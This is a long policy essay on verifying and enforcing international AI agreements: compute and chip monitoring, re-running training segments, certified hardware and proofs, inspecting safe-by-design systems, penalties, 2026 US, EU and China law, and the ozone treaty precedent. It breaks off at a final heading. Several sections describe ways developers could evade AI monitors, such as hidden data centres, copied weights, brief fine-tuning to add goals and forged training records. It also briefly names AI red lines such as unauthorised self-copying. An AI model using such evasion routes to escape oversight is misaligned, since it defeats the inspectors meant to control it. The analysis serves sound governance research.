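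A hidden AI project could finish before monitors find it. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years in breach of a treaty in force, while 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in ten months. Monitors could also notice a new site during construction, but not if the developer already had a building and undeclared chips when the agreement began. An AI project needs far fewer people than Biopreparat had, and it will need fewer still as AI agents take over more of the research. It also wouldn't necessarily cause deaths like those in Sverdlovsk, which gave outsiders something to investigate. Once the training run is over, the developer can copy the weights to other places within hours, so monitors who then find the data centre may not find every copy of the system.

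## Whether compute monitoring can tell a safe design from an unsafe one

Counting chips, or the operations they perform, shows how much a developer has trained but not what it has trained. Suppose two developers each run 100,000 H100s for ten months, one to train a Scientist AI and the other to train an unconstrained agent. Both sites draw the same power, give off the same heat and perform the same 10²⁷ FLOP, so neither satellite images nor an inspector's chip count could distinguish them. A developer that rejects the safe design could therefore break an agreement without a hidden data centre, by declaring one kind of training and carrying out another at a site that inspectors visit every week.

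### Three rules and the evidence they need

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, ban a particular kind of training, or require developers to use a certified design. Verifying a limit on size requires the least evidence. Inspectors need to know how many chips a developer has, how long they ran, and whether the work went into one model or several, but they don't need to look at the model.

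Inspectors enforcing a ban on a kind of training, such as rewarding a model for what it achieves in the world, would also need the training code and data, and evidence that the developer used them to produce its model. To enforce a requirement to use a certified design, they would need all of this plus a written test that distinguishes the certified design from every other. They would also have to keep checking after training, because the developer could retrain the model or remove its guardrail.

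Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks for inspectors: confirming that developers did the work they declared, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has an undeclared data centre. A developer that wants to cheat will look for the task inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the developer will hide a data centre, so the inspectors' overall chance of catching it is only 20 per cent.

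These methods can in principle check any rule about large-scale AI that somebody can state as a measurable property of models, data or code. But Russell told the Senate in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might permit a system only after international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They studied limits on training compute instead, because AI safety was too poorly understood for them to discuss safety-case approval in detail.

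### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors can't enforce any of these rules unless they know where the chips are. A registry would record each new chip at the factory and track it through testing, packaging and installation in a data centre. Inspectors would check random samples against the registry until the owner destroyed the chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should be. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start these inspections immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. Alternatively, the chip could answer signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make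 a different device answer in its place. This method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one.

A tracked chip can still train any model. Limiting its connections is one way to restrict what it does without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could receive questions and send back text, but it could not exchange training updates with other groups fast enough to take part in a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The connection limit would work less well if developers adopted training methods that exchange 100 times less data, and it would not stop the 128 chips from retraining a finished model by themselves.

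### Re-running parts of a training run

To learn what a developer trained, inspectors need records that the developer can't easily fake. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get them. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights from the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would later retrieve the snapshots and compare them with the developer's account. They would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number of them outside the system.

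Inspectors can test the developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. They start from one saved set of weights, apply the declared code to the declared data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved set. If the developer secretly rewarded the model for something during that stretch, the weights should not match. Inspectors can't demand a perfect match, because they can reproduce training only approximately.

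Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original run, so inspectors would take a sample. Suppose they re-run 100 of 10,000 recorded segments, chosen at random. They have about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 100, and about a 10 per cent chance if it falsified 10. Sampling would therefore probably catch a developer that lied about most of a run, but could easily miss one that lied about a small part. If the original run used 100,000 H100s for ten months, even this 1 per cent sample would need 1,000 H100s for the same period.

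A developer might also construct data or code so that the re-run reproduces weights it obtained another way. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. The re-run also has to happen somewhere both sides trust, because the developer fears theft and the inspectors fear tampering. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared computing facility "a tall order".

### Six layers of checks

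Because each technique has gaps, Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of checks to overlap, so that any one could verify compliance by itself if governments fully implemented it.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and cost in 2025 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of the code, data and model it ran | Unsolved security problems; might mean replacing millions of chips | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and updates can't fix most hardware flaws |
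| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware | Encrypted data is unreadable without the key |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers re-run some of it | Perhaps one sensor per chip, plus the trusted computers | Small runs could fall within the margin of error |
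| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start now, at low cost | Loyal accomplices stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start now, at low cost | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The features built into chips would reveal the most about a design because they record the computation itself, but they are also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

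Separate monitoring devices can be simpler and more secure than the chips they monitor, and technicians can add some of them to existing data centres. But their readings give only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s left 5 per cent of the work unexplained, that share would equal the output of 5,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Sensors are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high limit on the size of training runs than to confirming that nobody added a brief stage of forbidden training.

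Little money had gone into building any of this. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are secure processors that sit beside AI chips and monitor them. Another $2 million to $10 million was due to follow for a wider range of hardware. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods they reviewed to need years of research.

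### Putting every chip under inspection

If inspectors cannot establish with these techniques what some chips are doing, the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 would require the operator to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. Factories would have to stop making chips that inspectors could not track. The agreement is the only one of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that would gather chips into monitored facilities. In the regime they derive from it, inspectors have continuing access to the chips, cameras and sensors monitor the work, and trusted computers re-run parts of it.

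This reverses the burden of proof, because inspectors could end a training run on doubt alone, without showing that it was dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the regime technically sufficient for the chips it covers, because in the worst case somebody can cut the power to the whole building.

The same rule would make it hard for anyone to build a safe system. If inspectors could not recognise a Scientist AI, they would have to switch it off as well, and a large one would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP anyway. The draft is better suited to stopping large-scale training altogether than to letting safe designs through. It would also be expensive, because each large idle site would tie up tens of billions of dollars of equipment at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten leave commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, though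 these may be a government's main reasons for refusing.

### Hardware that runs only certified software

Russell wants the computer itself to check whether a program is safe. Present-day computers run any program unless they detect signs that it is malicious. Russell told the Senate that they should instead run only programs that come with evidence of safety. At first, the evidence could be a digital signature from an authorised software producer, which many web browsers already check. A signature shows who produced a program and that nobody has altered it since, but gives no information about its design. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the hardware would check before running it.

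Tegmark and Omohundro develop this idea, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A proof of 40 symbols, each with two possible values, is one of about a trillion strings to search. Splitting it into two independent halves of 20 symbols reduces the search to about two million strings, so they expect AI to find long proofs by breaking them into parts. Checking a finished proof takes only one pass through it, and a 300-line program can do this for one widely used system of mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the code and its proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

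#### What the proof would cover

A proof shows that a program meets a specification, so what it guarantees depends on what the specification says. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) conceded that "safe" is too general to define. He proposed that developers instead prove that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers, or telling terrorists how to build biological weapons. A computer might be able to recognise the first two. The third is much harder to express mathematically because it depends on what a sentence means and who is reading it.

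Neural networks are a further obstacle. Human experts needed what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort" to prove important properties of a small operating-system kernel, even though programmers wrote it to be understood. A language model's weights come out of training with no such structure. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Instead, an AI would use a neural network to learn a task, then convert what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks owe their advantage to how they learn, not how they run. They do not demonstrate the conversion for a language model, and they admit that it may require an AI as intelligent as the ones people fear.

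Proving that the code around the Scientist AI runs the guardrail before releasing an answer would be easy, but nobody knows how to prove that the guardrail's estimates of harm are accurate. LawZero would need proofs that the system learned correctly from specified data and that the probability of a bad outcome is below a set limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro list both as open problems.

#### Who writes the specification

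Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans set the standards, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. Society would agree on them, as it does for new medicines. Russell argues that proofs remove the need for a certificate authority, because hardware can check them on its own. That is true for each individual program, but somebody still has to decide which theorem programs must prove, and could choose a standard that is too weak or one that only their own products meet. A government that makes its own chips can choose its own standard or none, so certified hardware restrains a state that rejects safety constraints only if that state can't make or obtain other chips.

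#### Chips already sold

Russell admitted to the Senate that the switch would be "a huge lift". His lecture slides, *Safe AI*, describe a way to speed it up. Certified hardware would run only certified software, and certified software would run only on certified hardware, so businesses that wanted the newest programs would have to buy new machines.

Certified hardware would do little about a developer that writes its own training code and already owns uncertified chips. Replacing the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, although newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Until the old chips wear out, inspectors would have to find and watch them by the methods described above, so certified hardware could not replace chip tracking for many years.

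### Could an inspector recognise a Scientist AI?

Consequence invariance is the rule that training must never score the network on what happened after people used its answers. The rule applies to the training process, so behavioural tests can't establish whether a developer followed it. An inspector would have to rely on training records.

In one possible inspection, the developer fixes its training data before training starts and gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector reads the code to confirm that it scores the network only against this data. After training, the inspector re-runs random segments of the training and accounts for every chip's time. These steps would probably expose a long stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model would have produced a lot of new material and received rewards for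 it, and neither would fit the declared code and data.

Smaller violations would be much harder to find. Suppose the developer saves eight versions of the network and releases the one whose forecasts did best when customers tried them. LawZero's rules forbid this, but the choice takes almost no computing, and the training records for all eight versions would be accurate. The inspector could learn the reason for the choice only from the staff. A stricter agreement could require the developer to state before training how it will choose a version, which would at least reduce its discretion.

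The training data could also make compliance hard to judge. If LawZero released one Scientist AI and trained a second on web pages written afterwards, some pages would describe events influenced by the first system's answers. The records would still show a fixed set of past data, as the rule requires. Inspectors would need a precise definition of consequence invariance to decide whether this was a violation, and they would have to trace where the data came from to apply that definition.

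Consequence invariance also allows no exceptions, which makes it a poor fit for these methods. Baker and colleagues note that their methods could check a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but might not be able to check one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. LawZero has not finished an algorithm for contextualization, so inspectors could not yet compare a developer's version with an approved one. Even if they could confirm every step, they would show only that the developer followed the procedure. Whether the procedure makes the system safe depends on quantities in Bengio and colleagues' theorem that nobody can compute.

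### Small training runs that add a goal

Even an honest inspection of the original training run cannot show what happens to the model later. For example, a developer might train a predictor with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Training it further on a billion tokens of examples of goal-directed behaviour would take about 10²¹ FLOP, a third of 1 per cent of the original computation. A hundred H100s could do this in about seven hours, so monitoring designed to detect thousands of chips running for months would miss it.

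Such a brief run would probably not produce an agent as good as the best commercial ones, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning. A ban covering large reinforcement learning runs would therefore still have some effect. But a short program that uses the predictor to choose actions needs no further training. It could run on an ordinary computer and send queries to the predictor through an ordinary customer account.

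Inspectors would do better to guard a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so that weights can't leave it, and closely monitoring everything that happens inside. Anyone retraining the model would then have to use chips that inspectors could monitor. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips, or network taps, might be able to confirm that a model remained contained and that inspectors knew of all its uses. They doubt that power sensors or informants could do so, because a small operation's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and the operation would involve few people who could report it.

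To catch the short program, inspectors would also have to look at the questions people send the predictor and confirm that the operator filters them. None of this is possible once a developer publishes the weights, so an agreement that relied on inspection would have to forbid open weights for any predictor that was dangerous without its guardrail.

Imperfect inspection could still help willing developers trust one another. In the assurance game with severe danger, a company should adopt the safe design only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose its initial estimate is 50 per cent. If the rival then passes an inspection that clears every honest developer and catches 60 per cent of dishonest ones, the estimate rises to 71 per cent, which is enough. The same inspection would still miss four out of ten developers that refuse the safe design.

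### Compute thresholds as a proxy for danger

Critics of compute thresholds object that the size of a training run is a poor guide to its danger. The Scientist AI's original training run, for example, might far exceed a threshold and produce a system with no goals, while the later run that gave it a goal would fall far below the threshold. Improvements in algorithms make the problem worse every year. Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on FLOP may not capture what governments care about. They recommend setting cautious thresholds where nobody can define the danger precisely, and revising them regularly as understanding improves.

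Inspectors can use a compute threshold to choose which systems to examine, rather than to determine which are dangerous. Tax offices similarly audit large companies more often than small ones without assuming that the large ones are dishonest. The threshold then only has to be low enough to include most of the dangerous projects, since inspectors can clear the harmless ones afterwards.

This reply works only if inspectors can tell which projects are safe. Otherwise they must treat all large projects alike, and a strict size limit would stop a careful laboratory from training a safe system at the scale needed to compete with existing agents or defend against them. An exemption for safe designs would give every developer a reason to claim its design was safe.

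Baker and colleagues also doubt that monitoring can hold back a given level of capability forever. They see its purpose as overseeing systems near the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Thresholds are more useful for this purpose, since the most capable systems at any time tend to be those that used the most compute.

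### Secrets and the power to switch chips off

Developers would have to reveal much more to prove they are following a rule about design than a rule about size. To check consequence invariance, an inspector has to examine code, data and weights, which are what a company most wants to hide from its rivals and a government most wants to hide from its enemies. A device installed to monitor a data centre could also be used for espionage or sabotage.

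Shavit designed his scheme to keep models, data and training settings confidential. Baker and colleagues describe a computing facility where the inspectors own and operate the machines and the developer controls the doors and the outside connections. The developer could bring in secret material because only a small amount of information could leave, perhaps just a pass or fail verdict. This suits tests that the inspectors write in advance, but judging an unfamiliar design will probably require follow-up questions, and each answer reveals a little more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day ask the questions and then have their memories wiped, but relying on such an auditor would require first solving much of the problem of trustworthy AI.

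Monitoring can also concentrate power, especially if the technology enforces the rules as well as checking compliance. Some proposals would make chips stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres or favour politically connected companies. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. That protects honest developers from a single hostile inspector, but if one of those parties is the country breaking the agreement, it can withhold its approval and keep its chips running. Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker version in which inspectors see every licence but cannot refuse one. Inspectors would then learn of violations, but governments would have to stop them some other way.

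## Penalties, rewards and the developers they reach

Premise 5 is that governments would stop the dangerous projects they knew of. The easiest way to do this is to make developers lose so much by breaking the rules that they decide against it. If a developer doesn't care about these losses, governments have to take away its chips, electricity or staff.

### When breaking the rules pays

Suppose a developer would gain G by secretly dropping the safe design. Inspectors catch it with probability q, and it then loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average the breach is worth (1 − q)G − qF, so it pays unless

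F > G(1 − q)/q.

The penalty must exceed G if inspectors catch half of all breaches, 9G if they catch one in ten, and a ninth of G if they catch nine in ten. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 20 per cent reduces the necessary penalty from 9G to 4G. Better monitoring can therefore partly replace harsher penalties, but the chance of detecting a hidden project too small for satellites to find might be very low.

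The formula understates the penalty needed because it assumes that a developer loses its gain if caught. If inspectors arrive after training has finished, copies of the weights may already be elsewhere. A company that used an unconstrained system to win customers would probably keep many of them. If a developer keeps G even when caught, only a penalty above G/q will deter it, which is 2G if inspectors catch half of all breaches and 10G if they catch one in ten. F is also limited, since no court can collect more than a company owns.

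Penalties are most useful against willing developers. In the earlier example of two companies and a mild danger, a company gained 3 by dropping the safe design if its rival kept it, and 5 if its rival dropped it too. An expected penalty (qF) just above 5 would make the safe design the better choice whatever the rival did. Both companies would then earn 10 instead of 6, and neither would pay the penalty. But if the rival worked in a country without such a penalty, the company that obeyed would earn 1 instead of 6 and would have good reason to lobby against the law.

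### Developers that penalties do not deter

Some developers who reject safety constraints still respond to money. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary may comply if the fine is large enough, because it has shareholders. An engineer who publishes model weights on principle is harder to deter. He may fear prison, but he can publish anonymously, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

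Someone who expects AI to give him decisive power is even harder to deter. No fine could be nine times as large as the value he places on controlling a country. If he succeeded, nobody could punish him, so he risks the penalty only if he fails. If he values ruling the world at 1,000 and a life in prison at −10, even a 2 per cent chance of success is worth the risk, because 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.98 × 10 = 10.2. People who want destruction for its own sake do not count their own loss, so F is effectively zero for them, however severe the penalty.

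Governments can only reduce these people's chance of success, by keeping chips and weights out of their hands or by shutting down the project before it finishes. This requires catching a much larger share of offenders than deterrence does. A tax office that catches one cheat in five can still deter most of the others, but would-be dictators who aren't caught will keep working.

### Making the safe design the cheaper choice

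The company in the laboratory-agent example left out a check that would have cost it 5 per customer and prevented 30 in harm to outsiders. Governments have several ways to offset that cost.

A mandate requires the check and penalizes companies that omit it. It works if the expected penalty exceeds 5, and it applies equally to every competitor in the country. But legislators have to define the requirement in terms an inspector can test, and nobody has yet written such a definition for a safe-by-design system.

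Liability avoids this problem by making the company pay for the harm it causes and letting it choose the precautions. The company would spend 5 to avoid an expected liability of 30. Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only the $500 billion it has, so its expected liability is $0.5 billion a year. It would therefore spend at most a twentieth of what prevention is worth. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Both would require payment before a catastrophe, while somebody can still pay, but punitive damages work only if smaller accidents happen first.

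A subsidy of 5 would also persuade the company. Jensen and colleagues found that cheap computing can make a race more dangerous, so the subsidy should pay for the check itself and not for computing in general. But a developer that rejects the safe design would turn the money down.

Governments can also refuse to buy anything but the safe design. If public contracts bring a company 10 units of profit a year and adopting the safe design throughout its business costs 5, the company will adopt it. But if it can build a separate safe version for the government at a cost of 1, it will do that and sell its old product to everyone else.

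Restricting market access applies the same idea to every customer in a country, and it is the only one of these methods with much influence on developers abroad. A foreign company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European rules, even if its own government has none. Losing market access would not hurt a military laboratory or a cult, because neither has anything to sell.

### Weak rules that make products less safe

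The effect of a rule depends on which company it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. The generalist raises the system's safety from 0 to β<sub>0</sub>, at a cost of β<sub>0</sub>². The specialist then raises it to β<sub>1</sub>, at a cost of (β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)². In the simplest version, the finished product earns revenue equal to β<sub>1</sub>, which the two companies share.

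If the generalist and the specialist share revenue equally and no rules apply, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

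A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is trivial, but on the same assumptions a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the generalist would do better to keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, at least one weak rule reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

Rules for both companies can instead raise both safety and earnings. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than before. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other to do better, because once the generalist had paid for its share, the specialist would have earned more by stopping short of 1. This may be one reason why companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

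The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that both companies obey the rules or leave the market, and that the specialist can't make the system less safe than it received it. Anyone who retrains published weights to remove their safeguards breaks the last assumption. The first matters even more, because if customers paid nothing for protection against catastrophe, the generalist would provide none without regulation, and a weak rule couldn't reduce it further. The result is therefore most relevant to safety features that customers value. Still, a safe-by-design system gets its safety from its original training, so a law that regulated only the companies adapting it would put the duty on the wrong developer.

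### Slowing a rival down or speeding it up

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments with rewards in a race between developers. The race resembles the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Safe developers move at speed 1, unsafe developers move at a higher speed, s, and an unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

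A group of safe developers does better than a group of unsafe ones when the risk p is above 1 − 1/s, because the risk then outweighs the benefit of extra speed. But an unsafe developer beats any safe rival it meets, so safe conduct prevails only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. In the dilemma zone between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.

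In the model, a safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it, but this also slows the punisher. If the punishment halts the rival, safe conduct has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, even if the punisher halts too. A safe developer can instead reward another by speeding it up, which helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. With s at 1.5, a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.44 for developers that give rewards. These developers remain rare because developers do better by accepting rewards without giving any.

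In this model, unsafe development is better for the group when the risk is below 0.33, but very effective punishment suppresses it even then. Rewards do not have this drawback, so Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and punishments when it is clearly high.

That advice assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If it also harmed everyone else, unsafe development would be worth permitting only at much lower risks, and a regulator who didn't know the risk would have less reason to fear being too strict. The advice also assumes that developers imitate successful rivals, which isn't true of those that refuse safety constraints. They don't copy safe rivals, however well those rivals do, and they don't want rewards either. Only punishment can affect them, because it can slow them down without their agreement. A punishment that only takes their money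 would not work.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the main laws on frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but the Act does not cover systems built purely for military use.

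The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Each developer writes its own framework and can therefore commit to little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

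| Measure | What it requires | Largest fine | Effect on a refusing developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A process for finding and reducing risks, and some disclosure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Reaches it only if it offers its model in the EU |
| California | Mostly disclosure, and following its own published framework | $1 million per violation | Little unless it does business there |
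| New York (from 2027) | Mostly disclosure, and following its own published framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Little unless its model is used there |
| White House accord | A process of controls and audits, which is voluntary | None | None |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | None | Includes China's government, but binds no developer |

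None of these measures requires a particular design. A company could comply with all of them by training an agent in the usual way and documenting its tests.

The fines also differ widely in how strongly they deter. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty F deters only if q exceeds G/(G + F). Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $3 billion from a breach. A single Californian fine of $1 million would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 99.97 per cent. The largest European fine, $1.5 billion, would lower that threshold to 67 per cent. If the Commission also shut the model out of Europe, costing the developer another $5 billion in profit, the threshold would fall to 32 per cent. Losing a large market is therefore a much better deterrent than the fine. The Californian law may still be useful, since disclosure can raise q for other enforcers.

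Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It originally would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but even with that change the bill is mainly about process and disclosure. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) mentions bipartisan support for ideas that go further, including compulsory kill switches, which would at least be a design requirement.

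*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any law therefore needs either President Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

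### Washington's position and the talks with Beijing

The Trump administration has mostly tried to limit regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department was suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

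The administration's main safety measure is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor, and has a board committee oversee the whole system. The signatories acknowledge that turning these steps into law may make sense later. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and it faces no penalty for ignoring the findings.

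Trump opposes international rules more firmly. Before meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States was against any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi had called during the summer for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, though accepting such measures would be harder than calling for them. Neither government has offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

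In September the US and Chinese governments decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

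The Shenzhen meeting produced one substantive principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It covers how armies use AI but not how developers build it, and Bessent described no way of checking it. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a long pause by American companies would be dangerous, which makes it hard for Washington to offer China mutual restraint.

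### How the ozone treaty changed an industry

Governments have persuaded a whole industry to replace a dangerous technology before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member state eventually joined, set limits on CFCs, and later amendments phased them out.

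Chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs that did nearly the same job, so countries could join the Montreal Protocol without giving up refrigeration. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and restricted imports of products containing them. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade measures were essential to the treaty's success. Richer members also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined after governments had agreed to it. Market access and the subsidy gave countries that were merely reluctant a reason to join.

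The Montreal Protocol also had a serious breach. Members were supposed to end CFC production by 2010. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They inferred that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere could have accounted for as much as half of the apparent rise.

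The following year, Rigby and colleagues traced the source of much of the global rise in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how wind carries gases. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations did not cover every region, so the origin of the rest remained unclear.

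After China's government inspected factories and tightened enforcement, CFC-11 emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues (2021) found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the level before the breach. Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The timing suggests that exposing the breach worked, although production may have begun to fall in 2017, before anyone published the evidence.

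The treaty's success is only partly a model for AI. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists could detect the breach from mountaintops and islands without anybody's permission. A training run leaves no comparable trace. The first paper on the breach appeared about six years after emissions rose, but the damage in that time was small enough for the ozone layer to keep recovering. A large training run can finish in less than a year, so detection that slow would come too late to stop it.

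The CFC-11 offenders also differed from AI developers. They appear to have been businesses saving money on foam, so G was modest, and nobody expected a military advantage from CFC-11. Their own government was willing to act against them once the evidence was public. Factories could also buy a working substitute, whereas no developer can yet buy a Scientist AI, and adopting one might mean giving up agent sales.

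The trade measures could transfer best to AI. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere control the supply of AI chips. Their governments could allow exports only to countries that required a safe design and accepted inspections. As with CFCs, countries would lose more by staying outside as the group grew. This would work only until the countries outside learned to make good enough chips themselves, and only if a safe design existed for them to adopt.

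### When a state refuses

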